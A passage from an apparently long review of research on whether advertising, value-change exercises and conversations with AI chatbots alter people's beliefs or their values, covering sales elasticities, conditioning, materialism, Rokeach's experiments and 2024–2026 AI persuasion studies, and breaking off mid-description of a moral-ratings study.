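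Korkames, Stanley and Stremersch (2025), in *Meta-analysis of advertising effectiveness*, corrected a new collection of 538 estimates for selective publication. Imprecise studies should overestimate and underestimate the true value about equally often, but if researchers and journals set aside disappointing results, the imprecise studies that get published will mostly be those with large estimates. Korkames and colleagues fitted a line relating each estimate to its margin of error and used it to predict what a perfectly precise study would find. The average short-term elasticity fell from 0.09 to 0.0008 and the long-term one from 0.14 to 0.03. The corrected long-term figure is based on only 42 estimates and has a standard error of 0.03, so it is compatible with both zero and the result of the cable experiments.

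| Source of the estimate | Elasticity | Sales after advertising doubles |
|---|---|---|
| Shapiro and colleagues, median brand | 0.014 | +1.0% |
| Shapiro and colleagues, mean | 0.023 | +1.6% |
| Korkames and colleagues, long-term, corrected | 0.03 | +2.1% |
| Cable experiments of the 1980s, mean | 0.05 | +3.5% |
| Older reviews, long-run | 0.15 | +11% |

Some advertising does better than these averages. Korkames and colleagues found the highest elasticities for internet advertising, and estimated that an elasticity could approach 0.10 under very favourable conditions. The snack company Frito-Lay found in its own tests that its effective advertisements raised sales volume by 15% on average, according to Knowledge at Wharton's *How and When Advertising Works*. That figure excludes the advertisements that failed, so luck probably inflated it.

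### Information, reminders and liking

Even a reliable elasticity doesn't show that anybody's taste has changed. Suppose a campaign for a brand of coffee raises its sales. Some of the new buyers may have learned that the brand exists or that it now comes in capsules, which is a change in belief. Others may have liked it already and been reminded of it by the commercial on the day they went shopping. A third group may have come to like the coffee more. As in the beef example, the purchase alone doesn't show which of these happened.

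Sales figures also include purchases made out of habit. Someone who tries a brand of coffee because of a commercial may go on buying it for years, and Shapiro and colleagues deliberately count repeat purchases within a year as an effect of the advertising. By then the buyer may prefer that brand, but drinking it every morning did more to form the preference than the commercial did.

Since the three effects together usually add only a percent or two to sales, the average change in liking is probably small too. Sales may understate it somewhat, because people can come to like a brand more and still buy a cheaper one. To measure liking separately, researchers have to ask people directly what they like, or give them the same product under different names.

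### How easily liking changes

Laboratory experiments show that liking can change with very little persuasion. In 1968 the psychologist Robert Zajonc named the "mere exposure effect", people's tendency to like something more after repeated contact with it, even when the contact brings no reward. Researchers have found the effect with drawings, photographs, nonsense words and pieces of music. The average correlation between exposure and liking is about 0.26, equivalent to a Cohen's d of about 0.54.

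People's liking for pictures and other visual material tends to rise at first and then fall as they see the same thing repeatedly. Psychologists disagree about why familiarity increases liking. One explanation is that familiar things are easier to take in, and that this ease is pleasant. Another is that people infer that something they meet often must be safe, in which case even this effect begins with a belief. This kind of familiarity could also contribute to a growing preference for AI companionship.

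Advertisers often put the product next to something attractive, such as a puppy or a beach. Psychologists call the resulting change in liking evaluative conditioning. Hofmann, De Houwer and colleagues (2010) combined 214 studies in *Evaluative conditioning in humans* and found an average effect size of 0.52. The effect was weaker after people had seen the product several times without the attractive item, and stronger among people who had noticed the pairing.

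That last result bears on the old fear that advertisers can change tastes without anyone noticing. Much of the evidence for unnoticed conditioning came from a procedure in which participants watch a stream of pictures and words and press a key whenever a particular Pokémon character appears. During the task, one unfamiliar character repeatedly appears beside pleasant words and pictures, and another beside unpleasant ones. In *Incidental Attitude Formation via the Surveillance Task*, Moran, Hughes and colleagues (2021) collected 23 earlier studies that used this procedure. The average effect size was 0.20, but it fell to 0.07, not clearly different from zero, when they allowed for selective publication.

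They then repeated the experiment in 12 laboratories with 1,478 people. When they left out the participants who counted as "aware" under the original study's definition, the others still slightly preferred the character with the pleasant companions. Under three other definitions of awareness, the effect disappeared. The original definition had probably failed to exclude some people who had noticed the pairings. But a person can notice that a car always appears with a beautiful coastline without realising that this has made the car more attractive to them.

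These experiments mostly use things that participants have never seen before and have no opinion about. Attitudes to familiar brands are harder to change. *Can Evaluative Conditioning Change Well-Established Attitudes Towards Popular Brands?* tested conditioning over several sessions on the brands that each participant liked and disliked most. Some measures of brain activity seemed to show a difference, but the participants' own ratings did not change. The brands in the sales data were also well established, and their buyers saw the commercials among many others, often days before they went shopping. So an effect of half a standard deviation in the laboratory is compatible with a 1.6% rise in sales from doubling the advertising budget.

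### Labels, other people and old habits

Taste tests show how far a preference depends on a name. In 1964 Ralph Allison and Kenneth Uhl published an experiment in which regular beer drinkers rated beer from unlabelled bottles. The drinkers generally couldn't tell the brands apart and did not favour the one they usually drank. When they later rated the same beers with the labels on, they gave higher scores and preferred their own brand.

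In 2007 Thomas Robinson and colleagues gave children aged three to five pairs of identical foods to taste, one in McDonald's packaging and one in plain packaging, and asked which tasted better. The children tended to choose the McDonald's version for four of the five foods, including carrots and milk. The preference was stronger among children with more television sets at home, though these children may have differed in other ways too.

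This seems to be a change in belief rather than taste. A label creates an expectation that seems to affect how much people enjoy the food. The enjoyment may be real, but it depends on what they believe they are eating, since the beer drinkers' loyalty disappeared when the labels were removed. If people had come to like the flavour itself more, they would still prefer it blindfolded.

Other people's choices also have a strong effect. In 2006 Matthew Salganik, Peter Dodds and Duncan Watts published an experiment with 14,341 visitors to a music website, who could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands and download the ones they wanted. Some visitors saw only the titles. The rest were split into eight groups and also saw how often earlier members of their own group had downloaded each song. Popular songs became more popular in these groups than among visitors who chose alone, and different songs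 became hits in different groups. The best songs, judged by the choices of visitors who saw no download counts, rarely did badly, and the worst rarely did well.

Salganik and Watts later reversed the ranking, so that new visitors saw the least popular songs at the top. Many of these songs became more popular, but the best of the original favourites gradually recovered, and visitors downloaded fewer songs overall. This suggests that the false ranking changed what people tried more than what they enjoyed. Downloads, like sales, record choices, and somebody may download a hit just to find out why it is popular.

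None of these experiments lasted long enough to show what years of experience do to a taste. In *The Evolution of Brand Preferences*, Bronnenberg, Dubé and Gentzkow studied Americans who had moved from one part of the country to another. People who live in the same city see the same prices, shelves and commercials, so if their purchases differ according to where they used to live, the difference probably comes from something they experienced there. The paper attributes 40% of the geographic variation in brands' market shares to preferences of this kind, and reports that experiences from 50 years earlier still affect what people buy.

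Brand preferences therefore easily pass the test of duration. Advertising may have played only a modest part in forming them, since Bronnenberg and colleagues also list habit, learning about the product, and other people's influence as possible sources. There's also no reason to expect them to transfer. Someone who grew up with one brand of mayonnaise and still buys it at 70 probably cares about the same things in life as a neighbour who buys another brand.

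### Does advertising teach materialism?

Commercials for rival brands pull shoppers in opposite directions, but nearly all of them present buying something as a way to a better life. Years of that message might change how much people value material things, even if no single campaign does much for its own brand. Researchers who study children define materialism as a preoccupation with possessions together with a belief that products bring happiness and success.

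That definition mixes a value with a belief. The usual questionnaire for children has six questions on how central possessions are to their lives, six on whether possessions bring happiness, and six on whether possessions are a sign of success. A child who comes to think a new bicycle would make her happy would score higher without any change in her terminal values. The questions about centrality come closest to measuring a terminal value.

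*Children's advertising exposure, advertised product desire, and materialism* (2014) reports a survey of 466 Dutch children aged 8 to 11, who answered the same questions twice, 12 months apart. Children who saw more television advertising at the start were more materialistic a year later. The standardized coefficient was 0.09, so a child one standard deviation above average in exposure would score about 0.09 standard deviations higher in materialism. Greater desire for the advertised products accounted for the whole relationship. If advertising works this way, children first come to want particular toys and then, after wanting enough of them, possessions in general, which would be a transfer from tastes to something closer to a value.

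Measuring exposure first makes it less likely that the children watched commercials because they were already materialistic, but it does not rule out other causes. Parents who leave the television on all afternoon may also talk more about money, or give presents in place of attention. Unhappiness may also matter. Among Dutch children of this age, those who were less satisfied with their lives became more materialistic over the following year, but only if they saw a lot of advertising.

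The relationship was stronger in Bulgaria, where the government prohibited commercial advertising until 1989, so the parents of today's children grew up without it. In *Investigating the unintended effects of television advertising among children in former-Soviet Bulgaria*, Opree, Petrova and Rozendaal (2020) surveyed 273 children aged 8 to 11 at four schools in Sofia and found a coefficient of 0.14 between exposure to television advertising and materialism. Earlier studies in other countries had found coefficients from −0.07 to 0.11. Opree and colleagues write that advertising increases materialism, but they surveyed the children only once, so the explanation may instead be that materialistic children watch more television.

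Their measure of exposure was also indirect. They asked how often the children watched six channels, including Cartoon Network and the Disney Channel, and could not separate the commercials from the programmes. A third of the children attended a private acting school whose pupils often appear in commercials, so the sample did not represent Bulgarian children well.

Opree and colleagues found that, among children who watched little television, those who better understood that commercials are meant to sell were less materialistic, while among heavy viewers they were more materialistic. A critical attitude to advertising went with lower materialism, but here too a single survey cannot show which came first.

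### Experiments with materialistic cues

Experiments can establish the direction of cause, at least for short-lived effects. *Materialistic cues make us miserable* (Moldes and Ku, 2020) pooled the results of 27 experiments, with 3,649 participants in total. In a typical experiment, some participants looked at advertisements for luxury goods and others at neutral pictures, then all answered questions about their mood, their self-esteem or their willingness to help others. Materialistic cues such as these advertisements lowered individual well-being by 0.39 standard deviations. They lowered what Moldes and Ku call societal well-being, which includes helpfulness and concern for the environment, by 0.41 after two extreme results were excluded.

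Most of these measurements concern well-being or behaviour after a cue, not whether people had adopted a new value. Some of the studies measured materialism itself, and the cues raised it by 0.69 standard deviations, with a margin of error from 0.14 to 1.24. Results varied across studies more than chance would explain, and some participants may have guessed what the researchers expected.

Moldes and Ku describe the effect of a cue as temporary. They suggest that frequent exposure could turn it into a lasting disposition, but experiments that end the same day can't test that. They also judge that 37% of the studies had too few participants to detect the typical effect reliably. At least one comparison was not properly random. A stranger in Paris asked people to lend their phone, and those walking along a street of luxury shops were less willing than those on an ordinary stretch of the Champs-Élysées.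 The shops may have made people less generous, or less generous people may be more likely to go there.

One of the older experiments comes closer to setting two wants, a toy and company, against each other. In 1978 Marvin Goldberg and Gerald Gorn showed children aged four and five a television programme with or without commercials for a toy. According to Moldes and Ku's calculations, the commercials reduced the children's interest in being with other people by 0.66 standard deviations. The effect held at least briefly, but it is weak evidence of a changed value, because a child who picks an exciting new toy today may want friends just as much tomorrow.

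Attempts to reduce materialism are a better test because they usually aim at lasting change. In 2014 Tim Kasser and colleagues reported a randomized trial with a small group of American adolescents. Some attended three sessions that encouraged them to think about how they used money and to spend less, save more and share more. Over the following months their materialism fell relative to the comparison group, and self-esteem rose among those who started out highly materialistic.

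The change lasted for months after the sessions ended, which none of the experiments with luxury pictures showed. But the adolescents knew what the course was for and reported on themselves. They may also have changed only their beliefs about whether possessions bring happiness. The trial needs repeating with more participants.

### A lifetime of advertising

These results leave a large gap between what researchers have measured and what critics of advertising worry about. The best sales data show that extra advertising for a well-known brand usually adds very little to its sales, but the method used to analyze them removes the effects of long exposure. Shapiro and colleagues compare each store with itself over a few years, which removes everything that stays constant in an area. They also allow for national trends, which removes whatever affects the whole country at once. Their estimates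 would therefore be the same even if decades of commercials had made all Americans more eager to buy things.

The total effect of advertising over several years is uncertain because it depends on how much of each year's effect lasts. Suppose the Dutch coefficient of 0.09 is entirely causal, and a child sees one standard deviation more advertising than average every year for ten years. If each year's effect lasts, materialism ends up 0.9 standard deviations higher, which would be a large change in what looks like a value. If half of the accumulated effect fades every year, the difference never reaches 0.2, which would be a small change. A survey with two waves cannot show which of these happens.

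There is also no good comparison group. By one estimate children see around 40,000 commercials a year, and those who see almost none tend to have unusual parents or live in a very different society. Bulgaria went from banning commercial advertising to having a great deal of it, but its people got private property, new incomes and full shops at about the same time.

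## Experiments that try to change values directly

Since the 1960s, psychologists have run experiments in which participants, mostly university students, do exercises about a value in short sessions of around half an hour. Researchers can assign these exercises at random, which they can't do with the advertising children see as they grow up. They also ask participants about values themselves, which the experiments with fact-checks and commercials rarely did.

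These experiments study values in the psychologist's sense. Bardi and Goodwin, in *The Dual Route to Value Change*, define value change as a change in how a person rates or ranks a value on a questionnaire, whether it lasts for years or only an afternoon. Change of this kind is fairly easy to produce, but it is much harder to show that anyone has come to want something new for its own sake.

### Five mechanisms

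Bardi and Goodwin treat a value as a schema, a mental framework through which people interpret events. People remember what fits their schemas, forget much of what doesn't, and reinterpret the rest, so values should normally resist change. Values can still change automatically, when something in the surroundings brings a value to mind without the person noticing, or through effort, when people deliberately reconsider how much a value matters. These two paths resemble the two routes of the elaboration likelihood model.

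Priming uses the automatic path. In one study, Chinese people who were fluent in English gave more importance to individualistic values when they answered the questionnaire in English than in Chinese. Adaptation to new surroundings can use both paths. In one long-running study, employees whose jobs required them to direct their own work had become more self-directed in their outlook ten years later. People tend to care less about values they have no chance to pursue, but security is an exception, because people who lack it usually want it more.

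Identification also uses both paths. Someone who joins a group and feels part of it begins to interpret events as the other members do, and new employees' values have changed as they spent time with mentors. In consistency maintenance, people adjust a value because it conflicts with their behaviour or self-image. For instance, someone who starts volunteering for reasons other than wanting to help may conclude that they care about helping.

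Direct persuasion, such as a school lesson or a company's training programme, works mainly by the effortful path. Bardi and Goodwin give the example of business students who came to value power and achievement more, and the welfare of others less, during an MBA. The students were not randomly assigned to the degree, so they may have changed for other reasons. Bardi and Goodwin expect people to resist direct persuasion about values even more than about attitudes, and think most changes in values have other causes.

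Their model also predicts that the effect of a single cue or argument will usually fade, because the old schema still guides most of what the person notices and does. Lasting change needs repeated cues or challenges in the same direction, though a single long discussion may be enough if the person connects the value with many parts of their life.

### Rokeach's self-confrontation method

Milton Rokeach developed the best-known method of changing values in the late 1960s. He asked students to rank his 18 terminal values, then showed them a table of other students' rankings, which put freedom first and equality eleventh. A second table showed that students who had taken part in civil rights demonstrations ranked equality far higher than students who opposed the movement. Rokeach suggested that people who ranked freedom high and equality low cared about their own freedom but not about anyone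 else's. A student who had ranked them this way but thought of himself as fair could resolve the conflict by moving equality up.

Rokeach reported in 1971 that, 15 to 17 months after the session, equality had risen by 2.68 places among 176 students who had gone through the procedure and by 0.32 places among 147 who had not. Hollen, in *Value Change, Perceived Instrumentality, and Attitude Change*, adds that the students' attitudes to integrated housing, integrated schools and interracial marriage had not changed immediately after the session, but had changed when a different experimenter asked about them later. The students who had gone through the procedure were also more likely to respond when the NAACP, a civil rights organization, invited them to join.

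This is unusually good evidence, because politeness to the researcher can hardly explain a reply to the NAACP. Why the method worked is less clear. The students also ranked freedom higher, by 1.59 places against 0.22 in the comparison group, although Rokeach had accused them of caring too much about their own freedom. They may have raised it because they saw that other students ranked it first.

McLellan (1974), in *Feedback of Information as a Determinant of Value Change*, tested which parts of the procedure were necessary. He assigned 300 students to one of four versions or to a comparison group, and measured their values again four weeks later. The importance students gave to equality and freedom did not change significantly when he left out either the other students' rankings or the experimenter's interpretation. The interpretation made the experimenter's opinion obvious, so it should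 have been enough by itself if students were only trying to please him. The need for other students' rankings as well suggests that conformity played a part.

The subject of the argument mattered too. In another version at Michigan State University, the argument used happiness instead of freedom and labour unions instead of civil rights, and the ranking of equality rose no more than it did without any argument. When only freedom was replaced, equality rose by about two places. Rokeach may therefore have discovered an accusation that American students around 1970 found especially painful, rather than a general method of changing values.

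In 1979 Sandra Ball-Rokeach, Rokeach and Joel Grube adapted the method for television. *The Great American Values Test* was a half-hour programme that told viewers how Americans ranked various values and encouraged them to reconsider equality, freedom and a world of beauty. Stations in one part of Washington state broadcast it at the same time, while a nearby city did not receive it. People who watched without interruption raised their rankings of these values, and later gave more money when organizations with related aims wrote to ask for donations. This tested the method outside the laboratory, with real money as one of the measures. However, viewers chose whether to watch to the end, and those who did may already have been more generous.

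### A short speech about beauty

Hollen, who had helped Rokeach with his research, tried plainer persuasion. He asked 319 students to rank the 18 values and a week later gave 176 of them a 225-word extract from a speech by Rokeach. Rokeach said he was disappointed that people ranked "a world of beauty" so low, explained why it should matter to Americans, and pointed out that young and well-educated people ranked it higher. These students then answered five leading questions, such as whether the destruction of the natural environment was a serious problem. The others read about raising children.

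Students who had read the speech ranked "a world of beauty" 3.34 places higher than before, moving it from an average rank of 11.77 to 8.43. The other students ranked it 0.09 places higher. Hollen retested 61 students a month later. The 39 who had read the speech still ranked it 3.87 places higher than at the start, while the 22 others ranked it 0.14 places lower.

Hollen also asked about seven related policies. Students who had read the speech became more favourable than the others to three of them: beautifying highways, banning cars from cities and prohibiting non-returnable bottles. Attitudes tended to change most towards measures that students had already said would help bring about a world of beauty. One would expect this pattern if the value had changed and the attitudes had followed.

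But the result has other possible explanations. The questionnaire defined the value as "beauty of nature and the arts", but the leading questions were about the environment. Some students may have started to read the phrase as referring to pollution, which many of them already cared about. The students had also just considered whether pollution was serious and getting worse, so their beliefs may have changed too. And they knew that the man who gave the speech had also designed the questionnaire, so they could easily guess which answer he wanted.

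### Values as truisms

In 1998, Gregory Maio and James Olson proposed that values are truisms. Most people have heard arguments for and against a tax, but few have had to explain why it is good to be helpful. Maio and Olson reasoned that people who have never defended a value have few arguments for it, so just thinking about it might change how important it seems to them.

In three experiments with a total of 359 students, Maio and Olson had some students write down why values such as helpfulness and equality were or were not important to them, while others wrote about why they liked or disliked various drinks. Nobody tried to persuade them. *Changing Personal Values through Value-Manipulation Tasks*, a systematic review of such experiments by Russo, Danioni and colleagues (2022), reports that writing the reasons made students rate the values as more important. Bardi and Goodwin add that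 the effect did not occur for values that people already had arguments to support.

Later researchers attacked values openly. In a 2003 experiment by Mark Bernard, Maio and Olson, some of the 75 students wrote reasons for or against equality before reading an essay against it. These students ended up rating equality higher than students who had not prepared, with an effect size of 0.57. In 2012 Kevin Blankenship and Duane Wegener gave some of their 82 participants a message attacking equality. Those participants ended up less favourable to equality, and less sure of their opinion, than people who had read something irrelevant.

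Blankenship and Wegener suspected that support for a policy such as affirmative action might be easier to undermine by attacking the value behind it than by attacking the policy itself, because people have more arguments ready for their attitudes than for their values. If so, values would be easier to change than many of the opinions that rest on them, contrary to what most psychologists assume. But participants gave their ratings shortly after reading the attack, when they could still remember its arguments and had little time to think of replies.

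Ratings can also change when only a belief about the value changes. In an experiment by Paul Bain and colleagues, 143 Australian students read about obedience, ambition, power or helpfulness. They rated the value as more important if the description presented it as part of human nature rather than as a product of society. Learning where obedience comes from gives a person no obvious reason to want it for its own sake.

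### Changes in values that nobody mentioned

Maio, Pakizeh and colleagues report a better test of transfer in *Changing, Priming, and Acting on Values*. They asked 175 students at Cardiff University to rank 16 values, four from each side of Schwartz's circle: concern for others, self-interest, openness to change, and conservation (tradition, conformity and security). Each student in the four experimental groups then saw an invented average ranking, attributed to other Cardiff students, that put the four values from one side first. They read what sort of people hold such values and wrote why students might favour them. Finally, they ranked 16 values they had not seen before, again four from each side.

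The change spread as the circle predicts. When the invented students favoured concern for others, new values of that kind ranked an average of 2.34 places higher than the old ones. Self-interested values ranked 2.60 places lower, openness 0.13 lower and conservation 0.38 higher.

Some of this loss is automatic, because raising some items in a ranking lowers others. If the gain of 2.34 places had come equally from the other three groups of values, each would have lost about 0.78 places. Instead, the entire loss fell on the opposite side of the circle. The other three experimental groups showed the same pattern, while the rankings of students who had done a memory exercise hardly changed.

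Maio and colleagues therefore changed more than the position of a few words. But they had told students that people with these values showed "concern for the welfare of all human beings", which made it easy to see that social justice fitted these values and wealth did not. Students who wanted to resemble their classmates could have produced the whole pattern by applying this description to the new list. Only nine participants showed suspicion about the experiment's purpose, but people can conform to a group without suspecting anything. Students also did the second ranking in the same session, so nobody knows how long the change lasted.

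### Half an hour of benevolence

*Convincing Yourself to Care About Others* (Arieli, Grant and Sagiv, 2014) used no invented feedback. In three experiments with 142 undergraduates in the United States and Israel, one group did 30 minutes of exercises meant to make benevolence, the wish to help and care for others, more important to them. They read scientific evidence that people are kinder than most of us think and that helping has benefits, ticked off helpful things they had done, described one of them in writing, and wrote an essay to persuade others that benevolence matters. The comparison group did similar exercises about whether personality can change.

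The exercises increased the importance of benevolence in the first experiment, and in the second they also made students more willing to volunteer. In the third, the increase lasted at least four weeks. Russo and colleagues report effect sizes of 0.53 for the values, 0.64 for the helpful behaviour and 0.43 after four weeks.

That is a considerable effect for half an hour's work, but the experiments were small. The third had two groups of 29, and a difference of 0.43 between groups of that size has a margin of error of about half a standard deviation either way. Measuring each person before and after gives a more precise estimate, but the lasting effect could still be much smaller or larger. The first exercise also taught students something about what people are like, so part of the change may have been in their beliefs.

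A similar course had a different result in Italian schools. In *A web-based prosocial intervention can shape adolescents' values*, Russo, Döring and Barni adapted the exercises for 140 high-school students who were at home during the February 2021 lockdown. They randomly assigned five classes to do the exercises online and five to answer only the questionnaires. They expected the course to raise concern for others and, even more, conservation values, because people could protect others during the pandemic by following rules.

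Only tradition, conformity and security rose, and they were still higher four weeks later. Concern for others, the main subject of the course, did not change significantly. When the students described something helpful they had done, 69 of the 84 gave an example the researchers classified as concern for others, such as ringing a lonely friend. The researchers point out that concern for others was already very important to the students, which left little room for it to rise, and that the pandemic may have changed what being helpful meant.

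The increase may also be a coincidence. The researchers tested four groups of values and found only one difference between the classes that took the course and the rest (p = 0.037). With four independent tests, there is about a one in five chance that at least one p-value will fall below 0.05 even if the course does nothing. The analysis also treated the 140 students as separate cases, although the researchers had randomly assigned only ten classes. The course left its main target unchanged, so the increase in something else is weak evidence that teachers can steer values.

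### Duration, transfer and cost

Russo and colleagues' review covers 25 experiments from 14 articles, all based on Schwartz's theory, so it leaves out Rokeach's and Hollen's work. Most reported a significant change, and the effect sizes, where given, were small to medium. Fourteen of the 25 aimed only to increase concern for others, which most people already know they are supposed to value. The reviewers searched only peer-reviewed journals and acknowledge that failed experiments may have gone unpublished.

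Just two of the 25 experiments, Arieli and colleagues' third and one by the Japanese psychologist Hirose, measured values again weeks after the session. Hirose's is the only one in the review with a follow-up beyond a month. Hirose asked 140 young women how pleasant it would be to achieve each of their values. The women immediately rated the values as more important, but three months later the increase remained for only three: protecting the environment, social justice and social order.

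The largest effects in the review come from a simulated space mission in which four people lived in a sealed habitat for 180 days. Universalism fell by 1.82 standard deviations and benevolence rose by 2.08. This fits Bardi and Goodwin's idea that new surroundings can change values through repeated pressure, but the figures are weak evidence because the study had only four people and no comparison group.

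| Experiment | Last measurement | Transfer | Action or cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rokeach, equality and freedom | 15–17 months | Other questions about race | More replies to the NAACP |
| Hollen, a world of beauty | 1 month | Three of seven policies | Not measured |
| Maio and colleagues, four groups of values | Same session | Values not mentioned before | Not measured |
| Arieli and colleagues, benevolence | 4 weeks | Not tested beyond helping | Willingness to volunteer |
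| Hirose, many values | 3 months | Not tested | Not measured |
| Italian schools, concern for others | 4 weeks | Only conservation rose | Not measured |

Rokeach's experiment comes closest to passing all three tests, but the NAACP works for the same cause that his argument was about. Its invitation therefore tested whether students would give something up for that cause, but hardly tested whether the change carried over to other causes. An appeal for another group that students had treated unequally without thinking about it would have been a better test. In Arieli and colleagues' research, students showed more willingness to volunteer in one experiment and kept their new ratings for a month in another. The change may have lasted and may have affected behaviour, but the research did not show that a change in behaviour lasted.

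### Failures to replicate priming

Maio and colleagues did measure behaviour in other experiments, but they primed values without trying to change them. Participants rearranged jumbled words into sentences, some of which contained words about a particular value. In some experiments, words about achievement made people solve more of a puzzle and help the experimenter less, while words about benevolence had the opposite effects. In others, words about security made people tidier and less curious.

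These experiments built on earlier ones by John Bargh and colleagues, in which words such as "succeed" improved people's performance on a word search. In 2013 Christine Harris and colleagues repeated two of Bargh's experiments on achievement and found no improvement in either. Other researchers have failed to confirm that reminders of money make people favour free markets more. In a project involving about 20 laboratories, thinking about death did not make American students defend their country more strongly against criticism.

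These failures weaken the case for the automatic path, although none of them concerned the experiments on value ratings. Eight of the 25 experiments in Russo and colleagues' review relied on brief reminders, such as pictures of Chinese or Western culture, a memory of being comforted, or thoughts of death. Most had fewer than 200 participants and measured values soon afterwards. It is safer to give their results little weight until larger studies repeat them.

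The failures of priming matter less for Rokeach's method or for writing an essay in favour of kindness, because both involve thinking openly about a value. But these methods share other weaknesses with priming, including small samples and selective publication. Openness also makes it easier for participants to guess which answers the researchers want.

### Undefended values or passing attention

One interpretation of this research is that values change easily because people rarely have to defend them. This would explain why asking people for their reasons is enough to change how they rate a value, and why students who had prepared some arguments about equality held on to that value better. If so, a skilled persuader might find values easier to change than political opinions, at least in people who have never discussed their values.

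The questionnaires may instead record what people happen to be thinking about. Yuko Howes and Robert Gifford asked 276 adults how much they valued protecting the environment and making economic gains, and the answers varied with the situation the researchers described. In experiments by Jeff Joireman and Blythe Duell, thinking about death led self-interested students to give more importance to caring for others, but less if they had first read about an admired and ambitious student. Answers can vary this much without any change in what people ultimately want. The same doubt applies to shifts in rated values after people use a chatbot.

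Passing attention to a value probably explains most of the changes measured in the same session. It can't easily explain changes that lasted a month or more, although participants may have remembered their earlier answers and tried to be consistent. A better explanation for the lasting changes is that people hold many values without arguments to defend them. But then later persuasion could reverse the changes, unless people had since acquired arguments for their new position. That may be why the most durable results come from methods that made people work out for themselves what was wrong with their ranking of values, or write a case for the value.

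The benevolence exercises had an effect of 0.53, not far below the 0.64 of the long course on election security, and it seems to have faded less. This doesn't clearly contradict the claim that persuasion changes values less than beliefs, because the election course taught people something their party's leader denied, while the exercises asked a few dozen students to agree that kindness is important. A fairer comparison would give the same people equally long sessions on an unfamiliar fact and on a value they did not already admire, and measure the effects of both several months later.

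## Experiments in which people talk to AI systems

Chatbots make such comparisons much easier to run. A researcher can give one system several sets of instructions, assign people to them at random and record every word. Most of these experiments have dealt with beliefs and political opinions, but in 2026 several teams also used chatbots to study moral judgements, value priorities and people's willingness to confide in a machine.

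### Beliefs and political opinions

In 2024 Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand published experiments in which people who believed a conspiracy theory discussed it with GPT-4, which responded with evidence to the reasons they gave. Belief in the theory fell by about a fifth on average, and the reduction lasted at least two months. Belief in conspiracy theories that the conversations had not covered also fell slightly. Both changes were only in beliefs about what had happened in the world.

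Conversations with AI also change political opinions, but the effect fades. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), British adults rated their agreement with political statements before and after a conversation of two to ten turns. Talking with GPT-4o moved opinions 2.94 percentage points (41%) further than reading an AI-written message did, which implies an effect of about 7 points for the message and 10 for the conversation. With GPT-4.5, the advantage of conversation was 52%. A month later, 36% to 42% of the effect of talking with GPT-4o remained.

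*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) had 2,782 participants rate their attitudes again 5 to 10 months after a conversation. By then, 14% of the AI's original effect remained. The effects of human persuaders lasted no better. In a related experiment, either Claude Opus 4.6 or professional canvassers asked people to donate to Save the Children. About four and a half months later, neither had a detectable effect on a new decision about donating.

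### Petitions and donations

In *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) tested whether a conversation that leads someone to act also changes what they think. They ran two experiments with 14,779 British adults. Some participants talked with an AI model instructed to persuade them to sign a real petition on a subject such as nuclear disarmament or animal welfare. Others talked with an AI about something neutral. To sign, people had to go to a separate website, enter their name and email address, and agree to receive messages from the organization behind the petition.

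The persuasive conversations raised the share of people who signed the petition by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 points in the second. Support for the petition, which the researchers measured separately, rose by only 0.15 standard deviations in the second experiment. The conversations that changed opinions most did not produce the most signatures. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 across 15 combinations of AI model and conversation type, and 0.18 across eight persuasion strategies in the second experiment.

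Facts seem to explain part of the difference between the effects on opinions and on signing. In the first experiment, the conversations from which people said they had learned most also changed opinions most (a correlation of 0.87), while the correlation for signatures was −0.15. In the second experiment, telling the model to give information about the issue was among the best ways to change opinions, but it raised signing by 16.2 points, the least of the eight strategies. A combination of all the strategies raised it by 23.7 points.

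The two correlations near zero are only weak evidence that no relationship exists. They rest on just 15 and 8 data points, with margins of error from about −0.47 to 0.55 and from −0.60 to 0.79, so there could easily be a moderate relationship. All eight strategies also raised signing by fairly similar amounts, which leaves little variation for a correlation to pick up. The breakdown by prior support is more informative. Opinions moved mainly among people who had not supported the petition, while signing rose mainly among people who already had. The conversations seem to have given sympathizers a reason to act that day on something they already wanted.

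This weakens one of the tests for a change of value, which is whether the person gives something up. People in the first experiment also gave about 8 pence more of a bonus payment to the petition's sponsor, but someone who gave more may have cared about the cause just as much before the conversation. A sacrifice is good evidence of a new value only if the person had a similar opportunity earlier and turned it down. The sacrifices were also small, and the researchers were paying people to take part in the conversation.

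### A game with three proposals

*Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) came closer to separating beliefs from values. In its game, a persuader tries to make another player choose one of three policy proposals, each of which affects three outcomes. In the AI policy game, for example, these were the safety of language models, the speed of their development and public trust in them. The other player knows only some of the effects. As in the beef example, the persuader can succeed either by changing the player's beliefs, here by revealing helpful facts, or by making the player care more about one of the outcomes.

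In the last of three experiments by Moore and colleagues, players acted on their own preferences, which the researchers had estimated with a survey. OpenAI's o3 model persuaded its partners in 66% of games, and human persuaders did so in 45%. The researchers then calculated what a simple computer program with fixed preferences would have chosen given the same information. With this program in place of the partners, o3 would have succeeded in 12% of games and the human persuaders in 4%. The researchers suggest that people were persuaded much more often than the program would have been because the persuaders had changed how people weighed the outcomes.

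An earlier experiment in the same paper makes this doubtful. Players earned a bonus for choosing according to preferences the researchers had assigned them, so changing what they personally cared about should have made little difference. Yet the gap between people and the program was nearly as large as when players used their own preferences. It was 49 percentage points rather than 54 when o3 was the persuader, and 34 rather than 41 when the persuaders were human. Part of the gap may come from ties, because the program always kept its first choice when two proposals looked equally good, while a person could agree with the persuader without losing anything.

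The survey was also a poor guide to what players wanted. Before any persuasion, they chose the proposal that best suited their estimated preferences in only 146 of 370 completed games (39%), compared with about 33% expected by chance. The researchers analysed only those 146 games. o3 may have changed some people's priorities, but the results could also be due to errors in measuring the priorities they started with.

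### Pushing moral ratings up and down

Three other studies from 2026 asked people directly about morality or values. Two found changes that lasted for weeks, and the third found a change that disappeared within minutes.

Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, recruited 53 young adults through the University of Hong Kong. Each participant rated how immoral eight events were, from 1 to 9. In one event a manager promotes a relative who does her job badly, and in another a teacher hits a sleeping student's hand with a ruler. After rating each event, participants talked with a chatbot for five minutes and then rated the event again. For four events, the chatbot discussed the event and tried to change the participant's rating. For the other four, it chatted about a harmless subject, such as whether cats are better than dogs.

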